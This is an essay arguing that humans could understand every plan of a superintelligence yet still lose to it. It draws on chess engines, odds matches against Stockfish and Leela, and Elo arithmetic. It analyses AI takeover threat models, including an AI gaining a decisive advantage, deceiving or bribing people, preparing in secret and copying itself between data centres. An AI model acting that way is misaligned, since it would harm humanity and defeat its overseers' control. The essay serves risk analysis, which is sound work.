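# Why being able to understand a superintelligence's plans would not by itself prevent defeat

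## The argument and the claim it answers

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all the intellectual tasks that matter. People who think about the risks of AI disagree over whether such a system could overpower the rest of the world if it turned against humanity. Some believe that humans could, given time, understand anything an AI might think of, and conclude that no AI could leave humans as helpless against it as insects are against us. Critics accept, for the sake of argument, that humans can understand anything, but deny that this would protect them. People often lose to opponents whose moves they understand perfectly well, because the other side moved sooner, had more people, or made fewer mistakes.

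### The universality thesis

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, is the best-known defender of the universality thesis, which holds that humans can understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time and memory. He bases this on the view that the brain is a universal computer, which can run any program and so carry out any computation that any other computer can. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in the interview *David Deutsch* why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people, he answered that "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity" and concluded that AGIs and humans "have the same range". (By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, Deutsch means a program that thinks as people do and can create new explanations.) His 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* makes the same claim, that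 "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", subject only to limits of speed and memory, both of which technology can equalise.

In *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), the podcaster Sam Harris suggested to Deutsch that a superintelligent alien might get no further explaining the universe to us than Deutsch would get teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that a chicken lacks memory and doesn't know how to learn a language or what an explanation is. Humans have that knowledge. If the alien's idea took up a terabyte and the brain holds less, humans would need more storage, which they have been adding since the invention of writing, but not a different kind of mind. Deutsch later told the investor Naval Ravikant that visiting aliens might have faster computers with more memory, "but that's it" (*The Deutsch Files II*, Naval, 2024).

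Even if all of this is true, the proviso about time still matters a great deal. Ravikant includes it in his own version of the thesis in *More Compute Power Doesn't Produce AGI* (Naval, 2021), which holds that there is no concept a human being could not understand "given sufficient time and resources and education". Deutsch is just as open about it. He told Patel that there are many travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, that humans could not solve in the age of the universe. He also mentioned his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to learn it. Hall's brain is capable of learning Mandarin, but that capacity would not help him if he received an urgent message in the language this afternoon.

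The thesis is that humans could come to understand any idea in some finite time, whether that is an hour or a thousand years. A defender needs the stronger guarantee that humans could understand the opponent's plan before it works.

### From understanding to safety

The further inference is that if humans can understand every plan, no AI can decisively beat them. Harris came close to attributing this inference to Deutsch when he said he imagined that Deutsch's calm about AI rested partly on universality. Deutsch answered that the picture of superintelligent machines repeats the mistake of treating IQ as a matter of hardware. That answer objects to the idea of a mind of a higher kind, but it doesn't claim that whoever understands a plan can stop it. Several of his other statements are hard to reconcile with that claim. He wrote in his essay that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans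 are", and he expects some of them to be criminals. An interview listing, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, says he believes that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans, but this is limited comfort because humans have often conquered one another. Speaking of humanity's problems in general in *David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), he maintained that "we have what it takes" to solve them, but added that we might still miss a solution that is right in front of us.

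Deutsch's actual reasons for calm are separate from the universality thesis. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, he argued that an AI could not improve its own hardware in a runaway burst, because better hardware requires experiments, and experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. He also thinks humans could use the same technology to speed themselves up. He argued that AGIs would be people, whom a sensible society would admit as members, and that disaster would most plausibly come from a slave revolt by AGIs whom humans had denied their rights. These claims about experiments, upbringing and engineering each need their own defence, which the universality thesis does not supply.

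In online debates about AI risk, some people who accept universality make a weaker form of the inference. They conclude that a superintelligence would be much less powerful than others fear, roughly a very clever human with quicker thoughts and a larger memory. The forum essay *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* argues similarly that there is no form of intelligence beyond the human one, only the same operations with better equipment, and that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner "given sufficient time". The essay presents this as encouraging because engineers can study a familiar malfunction, even one at great speed and scale, whereas we might be helpless against a mind we couldn't understand.

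That last step is reasonable as research advice, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The essay describes an AI that works in milliseconds, perhaps with control of financial markets or power grids, and does civilisation-scale damage "before anyone notices". Researchers may be able to study a problem for years and still have no time to respond when it occurs.

In his exchange with Deutsch, Harris gave an even plainer case of knowledge failing to help. He imagined two competent surgeons on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know everything about removing an appendix, but they have no instruments, and everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese. Deutsch agreed that perhaps no knowledge could save the patient there, and added that nobody can get to the nearest star within a year because of where we are. He rightly considers such cases compatible with his view. He claims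 that knowledge can achieve whatever the laws of nature allow, and those laws apply to people in particular places with particular resources. People who relied on understanding alone to save them from a superintelligence would, like the surgeons, have knowledge without the means to use it.

### What winning would mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gave the outcome in dispute its standard name, a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a superiority "sufficient to allow an agent to achieve complete world domination", and adds two qualifications. First, the advantage is relative to the situation, since a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It therefore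 depends on the gap between the AI and whatever its opponents have at the time, including any AI of their own. Second, domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An AI could do terrible harm without reaching that bar, so a proof that no AI could dominate the world would not show that AI is safe.

Bostrom also distinguished three forms that a superintelligence might take, two of which involve no superhuman ideas.

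- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking, not merely faster or more numerous.

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that the outside world would seem very slow to a speed superintelligence. A collective superintelligence does best on work that divides into parts its members can do at the same time, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Neither has to think anything a person could not think, because a speed superintelligence has human thoughts sooner and every member of a collective one could be a mind of ordinary human ability. If either could gain a decisive strategic advantage,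 it could do so even if the universality thesis is true.

Deutsch's thesis is compatible with quality superintelligence, the form it seems to rule out, if the machine is good at finding plans that people can follow once somebody lays them out. Many students, for example, can check a proof they would never have found. The guide describes quality superintelligence as a system that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, and compares its lead over us with our lead over other animals, whereas Deutsch's claim is about what humans could manage in principle. The argument can therefore allow for quality superintelligence, but it does not need it. A machine that began with speed alone would not have to stay that way, because Bostrom held that each form could eventually bring about the others, so that all three have the same "indirect reach", whatever each can do directly.

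### The argument step by step

Suppose a thief on a bicycle snatches a phone from a pedestrian's hand. The plan is simple enough for a child to understand, but the owner can still lose her phone. She may realize what is happening only as the bicycle passes, she may see it coming and freeze, or she may react at once but be unable to catch the thief on foot.

Her defence needed four things, and so does any defence that works by responding to an opponent's plan:

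- The defenders can understand the plan in principle.
- They understand it in time.
- They act on that understanding.
- An adequate response still exists when they act.

The universality thesis secures understanding in principle and nothing further down the list. The whole argument then goes as follows.

1. Given enough time and memory, humans can understand any plan an AI could form. This is the universality thesis, which the argument grants.
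2. Defenders who have to respond to a plan will stop it only if they can understand it in principle, do understand it in time, act on that understanding, and still have an adequate response available.
3. The universality thesis secures understanding in principle. It does not secure timely understanding, action or an adequate response.
4. A superintelligence could make at least one of those three fail, by means of speed, accurate execution, numbers or coordination, while using only plans that humans can understand.
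5. Therefore a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over humans who are able to understand everything it does.

The first three steps are enough to show that being able to understand a superintelligence's plans doesn't guarantee safety. Step 4 is needed to show that anybody would lose, and it is an empirical claim with better evidence in some domains, such as chess, than in others.

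A defence's chance of success is the chance of meeting the first condition, times the chance of meeting the second given the first, and so on. Under the thesis, the first factor is 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other three is 0.8, which sounds fairly safe. The defence then has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 chance of succeeding, or about 51%. The number of chances each side gets can matter as much as how well anyone understands the game. Defenders who had to withstand five independent plans at those odds would get through all five about 3.5% of the time. If they instead had two independent chances to stop a single plan, their odds would rise from 51% to about 76%.

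Step 2 also covers only defences that respond to a plan, and some defences don't. A wrist strap would have saved the phone without its owner understanding anything in the moment. Locks and backups work the same way, and so, up to a point, does having far more resources, as humans do at the start. The argument is compatible with humans having a very good defence, but it implies that their ability to understand the plan would not be enough to explain why that defence works.

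The argument is about whether an AI could win. It assumes that the AI aims to win and gives no reason to expect this. Much of the optimism about AI comes from doubting that assumption. Deutsch sees no reason why an AGI brought up among decent citizens would in general choose to become an enemy of civilisation. In *A Motorcycle for the Mind* (Naval and Nivi, 2026), Ravikant is not very worried about unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, because people only run the AIs they find useful, which puts pressure on AIs to do what people want. He worries instead about malicious people with AI. The question of ability still matters in that case, since an AI that could win a contest for itself could presumably also win one for its owner.

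## How chess engines beat players who understand their moves

Chess is the best-documented case of people losing to an opponent whose moves they can understand. Chess engines, which are programs that play chess, are now far better than any human. Professional players use engines to prepare for games and can usually work out afterwards why an engine's moves were good, but none of them would expect to beat one on equal terms.

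### How an engine chooses a move

An engine has to work out what could happen next and how good each outcome would be. It searches by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. The number of possibilities grows quickly. If each side always has 30 legal moves, there are 810,000 ways to play the next two moves by each side and 729 million ways to play the next three. No engine can follow every line to the end of the game, so at some point it stops and estimates which side has the better position.

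In Stockfish, a free program that regularly wins the engine championships, a neural network makes this estimate. According to Stockfish's developers, the search then uses the value the network gives each position. For version 19, released in 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that another strong engine, Leela, had scored.

The engine then works backwards from these values, assuming each side will choose its best move. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions worth +3 and −2 to the engine, and move B lets the opponent choose between positions worth +1 and 0. The opponent would choose the lower value in each case, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0. The engine plays B, even though A could have led to the best of the four positions. A method called alpha-beta search avoids much of this work. If the engine has already calculated that B is worth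 0, it can reject A as soon as it finds the −2 reply, without examining other replies to A.

AlphaZero, an engine from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its network estimates who is winning and which moves are worth examining, so its search can concentrate on the most promising lines.

Both designs leave a record that people can follow. A player who asks why the engine rejected a move can look at the reply that refutes it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one position, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first put it on a more exposed square, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour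 is useful because the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, the most powerful piece, for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn has advanced, but losing if it has not. A club player can understand this plan once someone explains it.

Some evidence also suggests that engines use ideas people would recognise. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts represented inside AlphaZero's network, although nobody had put them there. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found an imperfect match in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy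 fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. People may therefore be unable to follow how a network came to favour a move, but they can still understand why the move works, which is the kind of understanding a defender would need.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The bishop manoeuvre comes from an experiment on how much of AlphaZero's knowledge the best human players could learn. The same team first described the experiment in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for patterns behind its plans. They kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than they fitted human games. For each remaining pattern, they made puzzles from positions in which AlphaZero's chosen move used it.

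Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
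| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The preprint gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, but the counts in the journal version work out to 47%.

The study was small. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but only 12 to 16 counted towards each score. No control group of grandmasters tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the gain could have come from easier puzzles in the second set. Schut and colleagues also point out that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, and they call the result a proof of concept. But the players had limited time and might have learned more from longer lessons.

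The researchers concluded that this knowledge is within human grasp, as the universality thesis would suggest. But world champions who had just studied AlphaZero's ideas still missed more than half of the new puzzles. The preprint describes one grandmaster who grasped the general plan in a position but missed the queen move that made it work. After seeing the solution to a puzzle, a player called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". The grandmasters had little trouble appreciating these ideas but struggled to find the right move themselves in a new position.

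### What learning does to the gap in strength

An engine could be superhuman because it knows things people don't, reasons differently about things they do know, or calculates more. Schut and colleagues tried to teach people the knowledge and the reasoning, but they note in their preprint that a lesson cannot transfer computing capacity.

Elo ratings give a rough idea of how much such a lesson could be worth. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, from which one can calculate the expected score between two players. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

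E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players expect 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and 400 points gives 91%. For a lead of 700 points, 10^(−1.75) is about 0.018, so E is about 98%. The weaker player can expect fewer than two points from 100 games, which might mean three or four draws and no wins.

Nominally, the best human is even further behind than that. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). In March the Computer Chess Index (2026) had rated Stockfish 18 at 3627 to 3665 in its slower games. The difference is more than 800 points, but human and engine ratings come from separate pools of players, and a rating only predicts results within its own pool. Engine ratings also vary between lists. Graham Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (2026)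 shows Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one list and 3829 in another, both for variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. Another engine tester, Stefan Pohl (2026), holds that there are no "realistic" Elo numbers in engine chess at all, and calls his own figures "Celo". So 700 points is a round figure rather than a measurement, but any lead between 600 and 900 points would give the engine an expected score of at least 97%.

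Schut and colleagues looked for difficult positions for their study by finding ones where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed. Suppose a grandmaster learned everything that separated the stronger version from the weaker one and gained the full 75 points. The engine's lead would shrink from 700 Elo points to 625, and the grandmaster's expected score would rise from 1.7 points per 100 games to 2.7.

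Engines are improving at the same time. When version 14 came out, Stockfish's developers estimated that it had gained about 80 points a year for five years. They measured version 18 at up to 46 points above version 17, and version 19 at up to 44 points above version 18. These gains come from games between engines and may not fully carry over to games against people. But two releases could easily have widened the gap by more than the imagined lesson would narrow it.

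Given unlimited time, a human could match the engine by doing its calculations by hand. Suppose an engine examines ten million positions before it moves, and a person checks one position a second without rest. The person would need about 116 days for a single move and about 19 years for a game of 60 moves. This is consistent with David Deutsch's thesis, which assumes enough time and memory, but the player would run out of time and lose the game.

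### How rare mistakes add up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, satirizes a related mistake in his short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes that players who know all the key ideas belong to a top tier in which nobody is truly better than anyone else. A visiting master beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman protests that he already knew every idea he saw in the game, and he may well be right. The master attributes the loss to a lack of foresight, because Humman barely tries to imagine how the board will look five or fifteen moves later.

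A player can understand nearly everything and still lose to an opponent who makes fewer mistakes. If each move independently has a probability p of being a mistake that loses the game, the chance of getting through n moves safely is (1 − p)^n. A player with a 1% chance of a losing mistake per move survives 60 moves about 55% of the time, while a player with a 0.1% chance survives about 94% of the time. It would be hard to tell these two players apart by watching a few of their moves, even though the first loses far more often over a whole game.

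The same formula shows roughly how well a player could play and still lose almost every game. Suppose a human never beats the engine but draws whenever he gets through 60 moves without a losing mistake. If the engine is 700 points stronger, he would draw about 3.5% of games, which implies a losing mistake on 5.4% of his moves. He would lose more than 96 games in every 100 even though almost 95% of his moves were safe.

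In real games, mistakes tend to cluster in complicated positions, so some games contain several and others none. A player with the same average rate of mistakes would therefore survive more often than the formula predicts. But a strong opponent can raise that rate by steering the game towards complicated positions. Many losses also come from a series of small concessions, none of which loses the game by itself.

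Outside chess, much depends on whether people can undo their mistakes. One losing mistake is enough against an engine, which will rarely fail to exploit it. If defenders could catch and repair nine out of ten such mistakes, a 1% error rate per decision would do no more harm than a 0.1% rate, and their chance of getting through 60 decisions would rise from 55% to 94%. This is a good reason to build systems that can recover from errors.

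### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Someone playing a much stronger chess player can be almost certain of losing but have no idea how it will happen. In *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky names this state of mind after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who struggled to write about a character far more intelligent than any human. As a program gets better at a task, people become less able to predict its exact actions and more confident about the result.

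Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that programmers cannot write a superhuman chess program and still predict its moves without a machine's help. They do know that it will try to win and that it is good at winning.

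He then imagines a second program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's legal moves. Your forecast for the next move is the same whichever program you face, but you should expect a much harder game against Deep Blue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized, whereas RandomBlue's unlikely moves are probably just bad. Your forecasts of individual moves leave out the important fact that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win.

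People who doubt that an AI could defeat humanity often ask exactly how it would. If Yudkowsky is right, the lack of a detailed answer is only weak evidence that the AI would fail, because anyone who could name the best plan would be as good at planning as the AI.

Yudkowsky's point doesn't show that the AI would succeed. Our confidence in chess engines rests on a huge number of games, and nobody has a comparable record of contests between superintelligences and humanity. To apply his idea to such a contest, one has to argue separately that the AI would be better at the things that decide it, and that being better would be enough to win. Yudkowsky also accepts that his principle can break down in very simple, closed domains where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, where a careful player can't be beaten. Defenders would therefore gain from keeping parts of the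 contest simple, for example by allowing an AI to choose only from a short list of approved actions.

### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

Chess has fixed rules, and neither player can switch to another game. In the wider world, an AI might bribe or deceive people, invent a new technology or do something nobody had thought to forbid. *just how good are modern chess computers* compares engines with the footballer Lionel Messi playing against children. The essay lists bribery among the things that could decide a real contest, along with how many copies of Messi there are and who starts with the ball. The stronger side should usually gain more from this freedom because it is better at finding good options. But the weaker side gains too, since people who control an AI's hardware can turn it off, while a losing chess player may not unplug the computer. This favours humans as long as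 they keep that control and are willing to use it.

The real world also involves more kinds of knowledge than chess, in which one player can be better at everything. The master in Yudkowsky's story admits that Humman must know many things he doesn't, though not about chess. A specialist may sometimes beat a generally stronger opponent. *Serious question*, a reader's comment on the story, cites DeepMind research suggesting that in many games, players of similar skill have styles that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. These differences in style matter less as skill approaches the best possible play, so they could help humans more against an AI slightly better than them than against one that was far better.

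In chess, both players see the whole board, so the loser sees every move that beats him. A real attacker can prepare in secret. Secrecy helps whichever side is better at hiding and detecting things, which could be the defenders if the AI doesn't know how they are monitoring it. If the AI is better at deception, secrecy puts humans in a worse position than they are in against a chess engine.

Missing information can also make skill less valuable. In a pinball example from the research group AI Impacts, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Nobody, however intelligent, could predict the ball's path beyond that point. Human affairs may have similar limits. *Playing in the dark* describes the talented analysts whom Robert McNamara brought into the US Defense Department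 before and during the Vietnam War. They reasoned carefully, but they had no reliable way to measure progress, and the war ended in catastrophe. Such uncertainty helps the weaker side when the stronger side needs a long, precise plan to work. It helps less if the stronger side only wants to cause damage, or can keep adjusting its plan as events unfold.

Taking turns protects the weaker player in chess, because even the fastest engine has to wait for a reply after each move. An AI in a real conflict could keep acting while people were still discussing what it had done an hour before. But people in that conflict could ask their own AI systems for help, whereas chess tournaments forbid players from consulting engines.

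The starting position is the largest difference in humanity's favour. Both chess players begin with the same pieces, but humans would begin a conflict with nearly all of the world's factories, weapons and money, and would outnumber the AI's bodies by billions. We can't tell from an engine's record in even games how large a disadvantage better play can overcome. Even a weak amateur can sometimes beat Stockfish when the engine starts without its queen.

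## How large a head start makes up for weaker play

An AI might plan far better than any person and still lose a conflict with humanity, because humanity would start with far more resources and even the AI's best plan might not overcome that advantage. This may be the best reason to expect humanity to win, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the AI's plans.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He argued that there is no point in discussing the details, because the amateur can't expect to win. In 2023, the blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur can certainly win with an extra queen, and set out to measure how large a head start he needed against Stockfish.

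### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players call this kind of handicap "odds". At queen odds, for example, the stronger player starts without a queen. titotal estimated his own strength at about 1100 Elo and played Stockfish 14 at the highest level the website Lichess offers. Going by the ratings, he had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game.

| Stockfish started without | What happened | titotal's win rate |
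|---|---|---|
| Its queen | He lost one game in ten | about 90% |
| Both bishops | Wins and losses alternated | about 50% |
| One rook | He won once in about 50 games | about 2% |
| One knight | He lost every game | 0% |

He tried to avoid large mistakes and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. His full set was worth 39 points and Stockfish's set, without a queen, was worth 30, so he began with 30% more. Once both sides had traded their bishops and knights, he had 27 points to Stockfish's 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

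Rook odds were much harder, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. The extra rook starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. For most of the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time he could use the rook he had usually lost most of his lead.

A head start also helps good players more than bad ones. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. The knight helps the child so little because the child will probably soon lose a piece.

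titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. He added that a less intelligent AI working with humans might therefore defeat a much more intelligent one working against them. The first point is surely right, and it rules out any argument that the smarter side must win from every starting position. He also admitted that his games say very little about what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real conflict. Even as a measurement of chess, though, the experiment had a problem, which was the choice of engine.

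### Why Stockfish was a poor test

Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. This works well in an even game, but badly in one it can win only if the opponent makes mistakes.

Suppose an engine is far behind and has two moves. A quiet move leaves it eight points down whatever the opponent does. A trap leaves it ten points down if the opponent sees it, but level if the opponent falls for it. An engine programmed to assume perfect replies plays the quiet move. But if the opponent would fall for the trap three times in ten, the trap is worth 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 = −7 on average, so it is the better move.

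Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, showed how much it matters for an engine to keep expecting its opponent to make mistakes. The paper compared a version of the engine Leela that did this with one that used Leela's ordinary search, both playing at queen odds against the same opponent.

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins when expecting mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
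| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela did better at 800 positions a move than at 100, but much worse at 20,000. Beyond a certain point, more searching makes it concentrate on the opponent's best replies, until it plays like a normal engine in a hopeless position. Joshi's version searches the opponent's replies normally for a set number of positions, then freezes the share of the search that each reply has received. If a weak reply has received 30% by then, the engine keeps treating it as 30% likely, however bad it turns out to be. The engine can then search its own moves further without assuming that the opponent has searched further too.

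By then Leela's developers had been working on odds chess for some time. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* says they began with a "contempt" setting, which makes Leela treat its opponent as the weaker player, and after about a year moved on to neural networks trained for particular handicaps. One of these networks trained on games played at knight odds against an engine that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Joshi's search then added about 150 Elo points in games against people online.

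### Strong players against an engine built for odds

In November 2025, 19 strong players met at a club in Jerusalem to play Leela, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook. According to *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, published by Lc0, the volunteer project that develops the engine, the humans in those games had an average rating of 2166, about 1,000 points above titotal's. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running at once on a home computer. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five.

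Leela avoids trades to keep its relative deficit small, whereas titotal traded pieces to magnify his lead. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Kaufman, who helps run Leela's odds programs, says this strategy also works against other engines, though perhaps less well against traditional ones.

Keeping pieces on the board also keeps the position complicated, which gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. The five human winners in Jerusalem found ways to simplify into endgames they could win. The losers seldom made obvious blunders. They missed complicated tactics that masters can usually spot given enough time, because they faced so many problems that they eventually overlooked something or ran short of time. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that playing against this kind of engine "feels like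 playing chess while tired". One serious error would make the game close, and a few small ones would then lose it.

Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Lichess bases accuracy on how far each move reduces a player's winning chances, so anyone who starts well ahead and stays there will score highly almost by definition. The losers' scores are more informative, because they show that players could lose the advantage of a whole rook without playing badly by ordinary standards.

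Even the best humans do poorly in fast games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players, played 16 games against LeelaKnightOdds, an engine that starts without one of its knights. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, ten of them in a row. Other players from the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win.

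Nakamura later tried rook odds at the same speed and lost by 9.5 to 4.5, with two wins, five draws and seven losses. He had the advantage of moving first in eight of the 14 games. Leela was running on better hardware by then, although Kaufman thinks this made only a modest difference. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win a 30-game blitz match against Leela at "queen for knight" odds, in which Leela starts without its queen and the human without a knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored more than 86% over the first 300 games, after which Kaufman allowed players an extra second a move. Of the grandmasters and international masters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong outscored Leela, 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day. The runner-up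 lost 32 to 25. Leela often blocked up the position so that its opponents couldn't see how to win without giving material back, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

Xiong said that playing many one-minute games against Leela at full queen odds had helped. People can evidently learn to use a head start better, but Xiong could lose as many practice games as he liked, and there might be no chance to practice before a first conflict with a superintelligence.

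Players also found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela usually allowed a draw by repetition while it was still far behind. A draw didn't help people trying to win a prize, but it would be a good result for defenders who only needed to survive. That result would be less reassuring if the AI could use the lull to gather resources.

### What extra time is worth

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, objected that fast games prove nothing because players too easily overlook something simple. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, agreed that Leela would perform several hundred Elo points lower in slow games. But he doubted that a strong grandmaster playing blitz was very different from an ordinary 2200 player with half an hour on the clock.

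Two sets of games against Leela at knight odds in January 2025 show how much difference the clock can make. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight games with an hour each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost instantly, as announced in Lc0's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He won two, lost one and drew five. The next day Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine blitz games at the same odds and lost by 8.5 to 0.5. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports both results and adds that after the first day of Benjamin's match, Leela's operators let it examine 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000. Benjamin's two wins came before this change and Caruana's games came after it, so time probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

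In games with one minute for each player and no extra time, Leela played without its queen against opponents rated above 3000 on Lichess's scale for such games, which runs well above international ratings. It won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58. Kaufman found that even the best players needed another minute, or one extra second per move, to come out ahead.

The Lc0 project has also tried to estimate how much thinking time matters at rook odds. It calculated one performance rating for Leela in slow games and another in blitz, each time taking the opponents' average rating and adding the rating difference that would explain Leela's score.

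| Games at rook odds | Opponents' average rating | Leela's score | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (Jerusalem) | 2166 | 71% | 2321 |
| Blitz (players from the world's top 50) | 2714 | 75% | 2909 |

The difference is 588 points, which Lc0 rounds to 600. By the Elo formula, that would raise one player's expected score in an even match from 50% to 97%. Lc0 puts the usual gap between slow and blitz play at about 500 points, and suggests that time matters more in odds games.

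The weakness of this estimate is that one sample consists mostly of young club players and the other of elite grandmasters. In Jerusalem, Leela performed better against stronger opponents, reaching 2417 against the titled players. Using that figure would cut the difference to about 490. Many of the young players were probably better than their ratings, which would shrink the difference further. But if Kaufman is right that a piece is worth more to better players, the handicap may have held Leela back more against the grandmasters, and the true value of time could be higher. The games are evidence for a figure of several hundred points, but not enough to determine whether it is 400 or 700.

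titotal was right that a large enough head start wins. A careful grandmaster with an extra queen and an hour to think would surely beat any engine. But a queen was enough for an amateur to win 90% of his games against Stockfish, while some of the world's fastest players scored only 19% with the same advantage against Leela in one-minute games. How large a head start people need depends on how long they have to think and on how well the opponent exploits their mistakes. Nor have engines necessarily reached the limit. In Jerusalem, Leela was still using a network that was a year old, and Lc0 expects its odds programs to keep improving much faster than engines for ordinary chess.

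### What counts as a head start outside chess

Humanity's advantage over a newly built AI could be much larger than an extra queen in chess. titotal imagines the world's armies combining against an AI that still relies on people for its electricity and computers, and remarks that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". If an AI runs in one building and its operators know that it has turned against them, they can cut the power, and the AI may have no good response.

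Adding up everything humans own would overstate their advantage, because resources, like a rook stuck in the corner, help only if they can be used before the outcome is settled. A country may have a huge army that is no use against an AI copying itself between data centres, and factories that would need two years to produce anything effective against it. Control of these resources is also divided among governments and companies that may not agree there is an emergency, whereas a chess player controls all of his own pieces.

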